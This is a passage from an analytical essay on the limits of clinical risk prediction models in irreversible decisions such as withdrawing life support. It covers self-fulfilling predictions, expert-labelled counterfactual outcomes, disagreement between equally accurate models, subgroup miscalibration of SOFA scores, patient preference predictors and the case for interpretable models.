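Checking calibration would have exposed the harm in the tumour example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but after the change only 20% did.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a less intuitive result. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed any group's outcomes. If the same prediction matches a group's survival rate before and after, that rate cannot have changed. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to it. Such a model may help a family to prepare for what is coming, but it has not improved any treatment decision.

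Poor calibration after deployment shows that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. The model may have led to harm or benefit, or the hospital may have begun to admit different patients. Refitting the model, the usual remedy, can also hide the evidence of a change. If statisticians refit the tumour model to the new data, it will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that prediction will be correct for as long as the hospital refuses to treat them.

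Calibration also cannot reveal harm that began before the model existed. Doctors were withdrawing life support from patients with a poor prognosis long before machine learning. A model trained on those patients can be well calibrated from its first day if its predictions match the outcomes of that practice.

### Prognosis and the effect of treatment

The hospital in the tumour example decided whom to treat using a model that predicted how long patients would survive under the treatment they had received in the past. But to make that decision, it needed to know how much difference radiotherapy would make.

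| Tumour | Prediction from past patients | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% | None |

The slow-growing group comes first if the hospital ranks patients by prognosis, but the fast-growing group comes first if it ranks them by benefit. Britain's Transplant Benefit Score is designed to rank patients by benefit.

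Greater accuracy does not solve the problem. In the example, the rule that fast-growing tumours kill and slow-growing ones do not is correct for 60% of patients under the old policy and 70% under the new one. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which simulates predictions that affect outcomes, warns that deploying the most accurate model may lead to too much or too little care.

For life support, the benefit of continuing is roughly the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment, since those who depend on it die without it. A model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates something else. Suppose 10% of a group would recover with continued treatment, but doctors stop treatment for 80% of the group regardless of who could recover. The records will then show a recovery rate of

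0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

or 2%. A doctor who reads this as the chance of recovery with treatment will underestimate it fivefold.

To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers need either a large randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. Randomly choosing whose life support to stop would be unethical, and hospital records omit much of what doctors notice and families say. Researchers have therefore tried indirect ways to estimate how many patients would have recovered if life support had continued.

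### Estimating the hidden recoveries

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts about patients' potential to recover. They studied 2,391 patients who arrived in a coma at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential to recover unknown. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the 564 in this group because doctors might have held back some treatments.

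At least three of 38 international specialists reviewed each of these deaths, with access to brain scans and EEGs. They independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Chance of recovery | All experts estimated less | Experts disagreed | All experts estimated at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
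| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

In 64% of cases, at least one expert estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or more. The median estimate was below 1%, so the 64% figure is not the share of patients who would have recovered.

The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistakes. To check for this, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. No expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less. This shows that experts can recognise patients who are doing well, but it gives little evidence of their accuracy in doubtful cases.

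The timing of the withdrawals is also concerning. Half of those based on a neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared patients across countries instead. The researchers took 497 patients in two international trials from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly for neurological reasons. The controls were 975 patients from South Korea and 245 from Italy, in studies where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. The researchers used age, the circumstances of the arrest and other data to calculate how likely each patient was to have treatment withdrawn, then paired patients with a similar likelihood and the same number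 of unfavourable signs from the European guideline.

| Matched pairs | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery among controls | Controls who survived with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, South Korea (133 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy (69 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, South Korea (298 pairs) | 1 | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italy (166 pairs) | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

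Lagebrant and colleagues weighted the controls to resemble the whole withdrawal group and estimated that 17% to 18% of the 497 patients (85 to 88 people) would have recovered well with continued treatment.

This estimate is probably too high. Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two unfavourable signs, and the researchers expected none of them to recover well. The other 194 must therefore account for nearly all of the lost recoveries, which implies that about 45% of them would have recovered well. In the same group's analysis of the guideline rules, only 36% of patients without a clear prognosis recovered well, although withdrawing treatment may have lowered that figure. Patients whose doctors chose to stop treatment would normally do worse than others without a clear prognosis. The matching probably missed some of what the doctors saw at the bedside.

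When the researchers matched patients from the whole of each study, including those who never faced withdrawal, they found no difference between the two settings, with 31% to 32% recovering well in each. This does not rule out the estimated loss of 88 recoveries, which is only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients. A comparison between countries could easily miss a gap that small.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and had no life-sustaining treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable markers in tests during the first two weeks had a good outcome.

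The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. None of the 16 predictions was wrong, yet the long-run share of wrong predictions could still be about 17%. The false positive rate could be as high as 9%, because there were only about 33 good outcomes.

Tests in the first week wrongly predicted a poor outcome for one of the 15 patients with at least two unfavourable markers. That patient recovered well and had no unfavourable markers by the second week. The researchers normally used each patient's latest result. When they used the first result instead, the false positive rate for absent pupil and corneal reflexes rose from 3% to 18%. A doctor who had stopped treatment after the first examination would not have seen the reflexes return.

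Leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn early also creates a problem, because they may differ from the rest, so Goetze and colleagues examined 39 such patients separately. Their markers were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment. The brain's response to nerve stimulation was absent in 48% of those tested, compared with 7% of the patients who did poorly and none of those who did well. A model built from the 101 treated patients estimated at least a 90% risk of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

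This makes it less likely that many of the 39 would have recovered, but does not rule it out, because the comparison assumes that the markers mean the same in both groups. The treating doctors also knew the test results, which may have influenced the care of the 101 patients too, including decisions after the fourth week.

### Ten ways to label the same deaths

Developers who train a model on past patients must label each one, usually as "recovered" or "did not recover". For a patient who died after withdrawal of life support, nobody knows which label is right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compares ten ways of handling these patients, using records of 2,676 people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,650 had died after withdrawal, and for 1,428 of those deaths the study had three estimates from the expert panel that Elmer had assembled.

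The last column shows the percentage of patients with unknown outcomes to whom each model gave a recovery chance of 1% or less, a threshold that doctors often use when they consider withdrawal.

| Treatment of deaths after withdrawal | Main assumption | Chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | They resemble the patients with known outcomes | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | The data include everything that influenced withdrawal, and some patients of every kind stayed on treatment | 31.0% |
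| Label them all "did not recover" | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | The measure of similarity is the right one | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate separately | All experts deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use the experts' average | The average is meaningful even when they disagree | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic expert | The optimist is right | 0.6% |
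| Use only deaths where the experts agreed which side of 1% the chance fell | Agreement means they are right | 10.9% |
| Use only deaths where all experts put the chance at 1% or less | Agreement on a hopeless case means they are right | 43.9% |
| Do the same, and also reweight the patients with known outcomes | Both the experts' agreement and the reweighting are sound | 42.7% |

The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927, so the usual tests would give a developer no reason to prefer one to another. But for 323 of the 1,650 patients, at least one model predicted a 1% or lower chance of recovery while another predicted more than 10%.

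Part of the variation arises because Schoeffer and colleagues converted each expert's rating to the top of its range, so "above 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. This pushed some predictions over the 1% line. But the models also ranked patients differently, and 74 patients were in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another. Recalibration cannot fix these differences in ranking, and there are no known outcomes to recalibrate against.

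Medical researchers often label every withdrawal of treatment as correct, which builds the self-fulfilling prediction into the model. The assumption is also odd for developers who hope to improve on doctors' decisions. Leaving out patients who died after withdrawal can make a model too optimistic, because doctors tend to continue treatment for patients with better prospects.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between these mistakes. Outcomes were unknown for 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, and 68% of the rest had recovered. For the patients with unknown outcomes, a neural network trained only on the known outcomes differed from the experts' average estimates by 41 percentage points on average. Training a network to follow the experts closely reduced the gap to 5 points.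 The AUC for patients with known outcomes barely changed, at 0.882 and 0.884.

The version that agreed more closely with the experts was less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, worsened from 0.116 to 0.407. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25. The network had learned to give low probabilities even to patients who recovered. An intermediate version scored 0.230 and differed from the experts by 12 points. No version was best on both measures, and the experts' estimates may also be too pessimistic, so agreeing with them does not prove that a model is accurate.

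### Clear cases and deaths that would have come anyway

Lagebrant and colleagues call the risk of a self-fulfilling prediction negligible for patients with at least two unfavourable signs, and the evidence largely supports them. Among the Korean and Italian controls, 413 had two or more signs, and none recovered well. By the rule of three, the error rate for such predictions could still be as high as 0.7%, which would satisfy someone who requires 99% certainty. The rate is probably not zero, since the same group's larger analysis found four errors.

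This defence applies only to patients with clear signs. In the two trials, nearly four in ten of the patients who had treatment withdrawn did not have two recorded signs, even though the trials had protocols for these decisions. A new model would be most useful to doctors in such uncertain cases, but past outcomes are also least informative in them.

Many of the predicted deaths would have happened even without withdrawal. The American experts unanimously put the chance of recovery below 1% for more than a third of the deaths they reviewed. Even on the high estimate from the matched study, more than 80% of the patients would not have recovered well. Counting every death after withdrawal as a lost recovery would therefore be a mistake. In the data of Elmer and colleagues, it would raise the proportion of good outcomes from 26% to an implausible 86%. But a doctor who requires 99% certainty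 needs to know whether 0.5% or 3% of such patients could have recovered, and the records of their deaths cannot show which figure is right.

Stopping treatment can be right even when recovery is possible. Elmer and colleagues accept that families may reasonably stop because of the likely quality of life or the burden of further intensive care. In the matched study, continued treatment would have left an estimated 12% to 19% of the 497 patients alive with a poor outcome, and some people would not accept that risk. To make that choice, a family needs to know the chance of recovery with continued treatment. If a doctor tells them that 98% of similar patients died, but not that treatment was stopped for 80% of those patients, they may stop treatment for someone who would have a 10% chance of recovery if it continued.

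Better figures are hard to obtain without harming patients. If doctors continued treatment only to test a credible prediction of a poor outcome, some patients would survive in a condition they had wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues instead recommend working with hospitals in countries where doctors already rarely withdraw treatment, while allowing for differences in resources and quality of care. Developers who must train a model on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced should state this clearly.

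## What a group statistic says about one patient

Suppose a hospital has a well-calibrated model, built from patients who all received full treatment. The model gives a woman in intensive care a 97% risk of death, so about three of every 100 patients with the same data survive. Her family wants to know whether she will survive, which may depend on something the model leaves out.

### One patient, two death rates

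In this invented example, a 34-year-old woman has three failed organs after an overdose. Of the hospital's last 400 patients with three failed organs, 388 (97%) died. Of its last 200 patients admitted after an overdose, 10 (5%) died. She belongs to both groups, and both death rates are correct.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, observing that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The mathematician Richard von Mises said that naming any single value as an individual's risk was "total nonsense". *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) applied the argument to clinical prediction.

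The doctors could instead look only at patients who belong to both groups. The hospital has had eight of them, and four died. That 50% death rate is more relevant to the woman than either of the other figures, but with only eight patients its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%. Matching on more characteristics would make the patients more like her but leave fewer of them, so the estimate would be even less precise. If the doctors also matched on age, they might find nobody to compare her with.

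Even perfectly calibrated models may divide the same patients by risk in different, equally good ways. Stern imagines six patients, three of whom will die. A model sorts them into a high-risk group of three, of whom two die, and a low-risk group of three, of whom one dies. There are three ways to choose the two high-risk patients who die and three ways to choose the one who survives, so there are nine possible models. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination, but each survivor is high-risk in three of them and low-risk in the other six. No measure of overall performance can show which of the nine a doctor should use.

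### Equally good models, opposite verdicts

Intensive-care scores can give very different predictions for the same patient. Stern describes a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two scores, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The scores had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. But the predictions were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of patients and 10 to 20 points apart for another 19.1%. The scores share only three inputs (coma, creatinine and blood oxygen), so each compares the patient with a different group. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that such models should not decide the care of individual patients.

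Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can make conflicting predictions for the same person, even when they use the same inputs and the same data. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images such as CT scans, X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, the copies did not differ significantly in accuracy, apart from two models in one combination. Yet the copies disagreed on 1.2% of images in the most stable combination and 50% in the least stable.

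An image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 copies disagreed with the others, so these figures are higher than the rate at which two randomly chosen copies would disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a more useful rule that if the copies are well calibrated as a group, two of them will disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two copies of a model that is 90% accurate would give different answers for about one patient in ten.

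More accurate models should disagree less, and the experiments support this. On breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also recommend running several models and referring a case to a human expert when they disagree, although this cannot catch the cases that every copy gets wrong.

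A decision based on one model's prediction is harder to justify to the person it affects when equally accurate models disagree about that person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of someone refused a loan that would have been approved under an equally accurate model. A family could object much more strongly if a hospital stopped life support because of one model's prediction when an equally accurate model had predicted recovery.

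An algorithm called Reconcile can sometimes resolve the disagreement. It finds groups of people for whom two models give very different predictions, then uses recorded outcomes to correct whichever model is further from the truth. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) found that this quickly made the models' predictions almost identical. But the method only works if the recorded outcomes show which model was more accurate. It could not settle the differences between the ten coma models that Schoeffer and colleagues compared, because the patients the models disagreed about had died after doctors withdrew treatment, and no one can tell whether they would have recovered with it.

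### Refitting a model on resampled patients

A developer can measure some of a model's instability using only the original data. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* sets out the procedure:

1. Draw patients at random from the dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
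2. Build a new model from this sample, following exactly the same steps as before.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times and compare the predictions for each patient.

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends plotting each patient's new predictions against the original one to show how widely they spread.

How much that spread matters depends on the threshold. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a range of 10% to 30% when researchers refitted the model. That range was all above the 8% threshold for high risk, so the child's classification did not change. *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* suggests counting a dataset as large enough if patients some distance from the treatment threshold have only a small chance of ending up on the other side when the model is rebuilt from new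 data.

A threshold of 99% leaves little room for instability in the predictions. If refitting the model lowers a patient's predicted risk of death by only 2.2 percentage points, from 99.2% to 97%, the predicted chance of survival rises almost fourfold, from 0.8% to 3%.

Resampling also misses much of the uncertainty, because every new model uses the same method and patients from the same source. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) built 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them to the same 100 patients. They varied the statistical method, the way of measuring tumours, the handling of missing data, and whether the training patients came from a hospital in Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

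When only the sample of training patients varied, the middle 95% of predictions for a given patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the range was 39 points on average even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. On average, 11% of models placed a patient on the opposite side of the 10% risk threshold for surgery from the majority. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so the usual performance figures did not reveal how much individual predictions varied.

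The larger training sets were synthetic, although Barreñada and colleagues generated them from real patients' records. The exercise may also understate the uncertainty, because every model used the same six predictors. But a hospital in Leuven would have good reason to prefer a model built from its own patients to one built from patients in Rome, so these models are not all equally credible.

### Correct overall, wrong for a subgroup

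Calibration across a whole population can hide errors in one part of it. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, most American states had plans for rationing care in a crisis. Most of these plans relied largely on SOFA, according to ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies. If ventilators ran short, patients with low scores would get them first.

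In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Miller, Han and colleagues tested the score on 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals. The table uses the four priority levels of a widely copied plan from Pennsylvania.

| SOFA score | Priority | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | First | 3.8% | 2.7% |
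| 6–8 | Second | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | Third | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | Last | 50.1% | 47.7% |

In the first row, 3.6% of all patients died. A model that predicted a 3.6% risk for everyone in that row would be perfectly calibrated overall and nearly right for White patients. It would overestimate the risk by a third for Black patients, who made up only 15% of the row. The difference in the third row is in the other direction but was not statistically significant.

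Miller and colleagues found that raising the cutoffs for Black patients by two points would roughly equalise the death rates of Black and White patients who qualified for treatment. In a severe shortage, only the first row would receive intensive care, and by that standard the Pennsylvania plan would wrongly exclude Black patients in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, it would exclude only the last row, wrongly in 379 of the 669 stays by Black patients. About half of the patients in the last row survived, so a patient given low priority was far from certain to die.

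One possible cause is creatinine, which SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than White patients with the same kidney function. Black patients' death rate could also have been lower because they were nearly eight years younger on average and doctors had limited treatment in 5.6% of their stays, compared with 9.7% for White patients. But a racial difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and when they included only patients who received full treatment.

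The data came from 2014 and 2015, so none of these patients had Covid-19. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals during the pandemic, 90% of them with a positive Covid-19 test. None of the hospitals put its rationing plan into effect, so rationing did not distort the outcomes. The next table gives the results from the ten hospitals in the validation group. In the table, "died" includes patients who moved to a hospice.

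| Group | Deaths that SOFA predicted | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |
| Black | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| White | 13.7% | 14.5% |

The errors by age were much larger than those by race. SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54 in these hospitals, barely better than chance. Adding age raised it to 0.62 and corrected most of the error across age groups, but the average prediction for Black patients fell only from 13.6% to 13.4%. Many states had removed age from their plans, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Removing age protects older patients from a rule that counts their age against them, but younger patients may lose treatment because the score overestimates their risk.

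The errors may be smaller for the sickest patients. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found SOFA better calibrated at scores of 12 or more. Doctors are most likely to withdraw treatment in this range, when several organs have failed. Rationing in a severe shortage would instead depend on the lower cutoffs, where the racial differences were clearer.

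SOFA-2, an update published in October 2025, may have reduced the racial differences but not the differences by age. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. Its discrimination did not differ significantly between recorded racial groups, but it predicted too many deaths among younger patients and too few among those aged 75 or over. It also predicted too few deaths among the 14.3% of patients whose race was not recorded. Of these, 14.1% died, compared with 7.2% of all patients, so the results for the recorded groups may not hold for everyone.

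Checking more subgroups leads back to the reference class problem. A hospital may have enough patients to test a score separately by race, age and language, but not enough to test it on older Black patients who speak little English.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Researchers have also proposed using group statistics to predict patients' wishes. When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors in many countries ask relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen, under a principle called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should follow that decision.

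Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which their accuracy rarely exceeded 68%.

In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want if they had various illnesses. A statistical model would then relate their answers to traits such as age, education and religion, and estimate what an unconscious patient with similar traits would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version based on a language model further trained on material about the individual patient, which could include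 emails, health records and interviews.

Critics of the personalised version built the first working predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It tested one model with only demographic data, a second with data likely to be in health records, and a third with more detail about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

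Tests of language models have produced similar figures. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a sample of each patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently a conference report on the same work, involved 50 synthetic patients and compared GPT-4 with caregivers who were right 50% of the time. GPT-4's advantage almost disappears against relatives who are right 68% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

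In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) report 86.7% agreement between participants and an AI agent for planning future care. Agreement is an easier standard to meet than prediction, because people may accept a suggestion they would not have thought of themselves.

Overall accuracy also does not show how often a predictor makes the more dangerous error of predicting that someone would refuse treatment they wanted. Suppose 700 of 1,000 unconscious patients would want resuscitation and 300 would refuse it, and a predictor is right about 70% of each group. It correctly predicts refusal for 210 of the 300 but wrongly predicts it for 210 of the 700, so half of its predictions of refusal are wrong. Relatives who were right about 68% of each group would do slightly worse, with 52% of their predictions of refusal wrong. Neither error rate is low enough to justify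 withholding treatment without other evidence.

Many ethicists would object even to an accurate predictor. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that demographic predictions threaten patients' autonomy because medical decisions should reflect their own values. Suppose a woman would refuse resuscitation because of how her mother died. A model that predicts refusal because most women her age refuse would be right, but for a reason unrelated to hers. The demographic patterns may also have troubling causes. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on such choices could produce predictions that reflect this mistrust even for a patient who doesn't share it.

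In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that relatives guess too, and that some patients have no relatives to ask. They argue that knowing whether a patient would want treatment helps even if nobody knows the patient's reasons. They also reject Rzepinski and colleagues' demand that predictions match the patient's wishes with certainty, because no relative could meet that standard. They want predictors to inform relatives and doctors, not replace them.

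This is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but it only partly answers the objection about autonomy. A relative's authority does not depend only on accuracy, because the patient may have chosen that person to decide, and doctors can ask a relative for reasons. A patient could give a predictor some authority by agreeing to its use in advance. Earp and colleagues discuss a better option, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive and the patient corrects and approves it while still able to. The directive then records the patient's own choice, so its authority no longer depends on the accuracy of the model's prediction.

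### Can group statistics justify an irreversible act?

If no patient has a single true risk, it can seem wrong to let someone die because of a predicted percentage. Stern argues that disagreement between models weakens the case for using them in individual care, though not for allocating resources. Barreñada and colleagues think a model's benefit to patients as a whole justifies using it, provided that doctors acknowledge the uncertainty and consider its predictions without being bound by them.

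A complete ban on group statistics would rule out most of medicine. Removing an organ is irreversible, and surgeons do it because of what happened to earlier patients with similar tumours. A doctor who ignores the model and relies on experience is also generalising from a group, usually a smaller one with no written record. Continuing treatment is a decision too, and the evidence that it might work also comes from other patients.

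An average benefit is a weaker justification for using a model when its errors can be fatal. A patient sent on an unnecessary clinic visit may still benefit from the model on another occasion, but a patient who dies because of a false prediction cannot. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which covers patients with prolonged seizures, accepts group evidence but requires high certainty. The guideline panel judged that most patients and families would consider a wrongful death far worse than a long period of uncertainty, although it recognised that some people dread prolonged dependence on life support.

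The reference class problem also shrinks as a group's death rate approaches 100%, because it matters less which other groups the patient belongs to. If 3% of a group would recover, a subgroup containing a tenth of the patients could have a recovery rate of up to 30%, because all the recoveries might fall within it. If only 0.1% of the group would recover, the rate in a subgroup of that size cannot exceed 1%.

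Even then, small subgroups remain a problem. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with at least two unfavourable signs after cardiac arrest recovered well. A subgroup making up a tenth of them would have about 41 patients, and by the rule of three, no good recoveries among 41 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. A doctor who knows of a reason why one patient might differ from the rest, such as a drug still in the body, therefore cannot use the group's record to dismiss that reason.

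The 34-year-old woman has such a reason. Only eight of the 400 patients with three failed organs had taken an overdose, and four of those eight lived. If all eight had lived, the death rate for the 400 would still have been 96%.

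## Whether a model used for irreversible decisions must be interpretable

A doctor who wants to allow for the young woman's overdose has to know whether the model already includes it. Otherwise, the doctor could count the overdose twice by adjusting her predicted risk, or ignore the best reason for hope by leaving the figure alone. The doctor can check what a points score includes, but with a black box, as Rudin points out, it is very hard to judge how far outside information should change the prediction.

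An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate terms, that lets people follow how it gets from a patient's data to a prediction. The argument for requiring such models in irreversible decisions has four premises:

1. Tests of accuracy miss some dangerous errors.
2. People who inspect a model can find those errors.
3. Interpretable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes.
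4. When the harm is irreversible, finding the error after deployment is too late.

If all four are true, a hospital that relies on a black box when it withdraws treatment risks patients' lives for very little gain.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project of the mid-1990s. It is the best-known evidence that inspecting a model can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

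The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, reports that the team asked doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide on admission might have sent them home without that care.

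An accuracy test would miss this. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, which matches the death rate in the test records, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. A model that predicted 20% would do worse on the test, although a doctor needs that figure when deciding whether to send someone home.

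The researchers rejected the neural networks as too risky. They could have fixed the asthma problem by removing that variable or retraining without those patients, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led a network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

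In an example with invented weights, a patient's other characteristics add up to −2.2, which the logistic function converts to a 10% risk of death. An asthma weight of −0.5 lowers the total to −2.7 and the risk to 6%. Correcting the weight to +0.5 raises the total to −1.7 and the risk to 15%. A hospital that admits patients whose risk is above 8% would admit this patient only after the correction.

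Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the project with a more flexible model:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables. The model had 46 variables and 10 pairs, and a doctor could look at every curve and redraw any that seemed wrong. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

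### What inspection can miss

Although the original project had readable models, nobody working on it had recognised the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but an error that agrees with their expectations is much harder to notice.

Inspection is a poor defence against self-fulfilling predictions, and this weakness is serious for decisions to withdraw life support. Suppose a model of recovery from coma gives too much weight to absent reflexes on the first day, because doctors used to stop treatment for patients without them. Doctors who inspect the model will probably find that weight reasonable, because they share the belief that led earlier doctors to stop treatment and so produced the deaths in the data.

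It is also debatable whether the pneumonia networks were wrong. They estimated the risk of death under usual care, and that risk was low for patients with asthma. The mistake was to use this estimate to decide who needed that care. Treatment affected every patient's outcome, so correcting the asthma weight leaves the same fault elsewhere in the model, where it is harder to see. On this view, the researchers should have asked what their data could show before training anything, which did not require a readable model. But they raised the question with the doctors only after a readable rule prompted them to.

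Large models are hard to inspect even when each part is simple. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict hospital readmission within 30 days. To show that people could understand it, they examined the six terms that contributed most to each of three patients' risk. They also warn against interpreting the curves as causal. For example, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, or a quirk of the data.

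The Riyadh program's rules were readable and fit into a small table, but only a test on patients in Glasgow showed how often they were wrong there. Because they were simple, Hope and Plenderleith could then trace most of the errors to a few rules.

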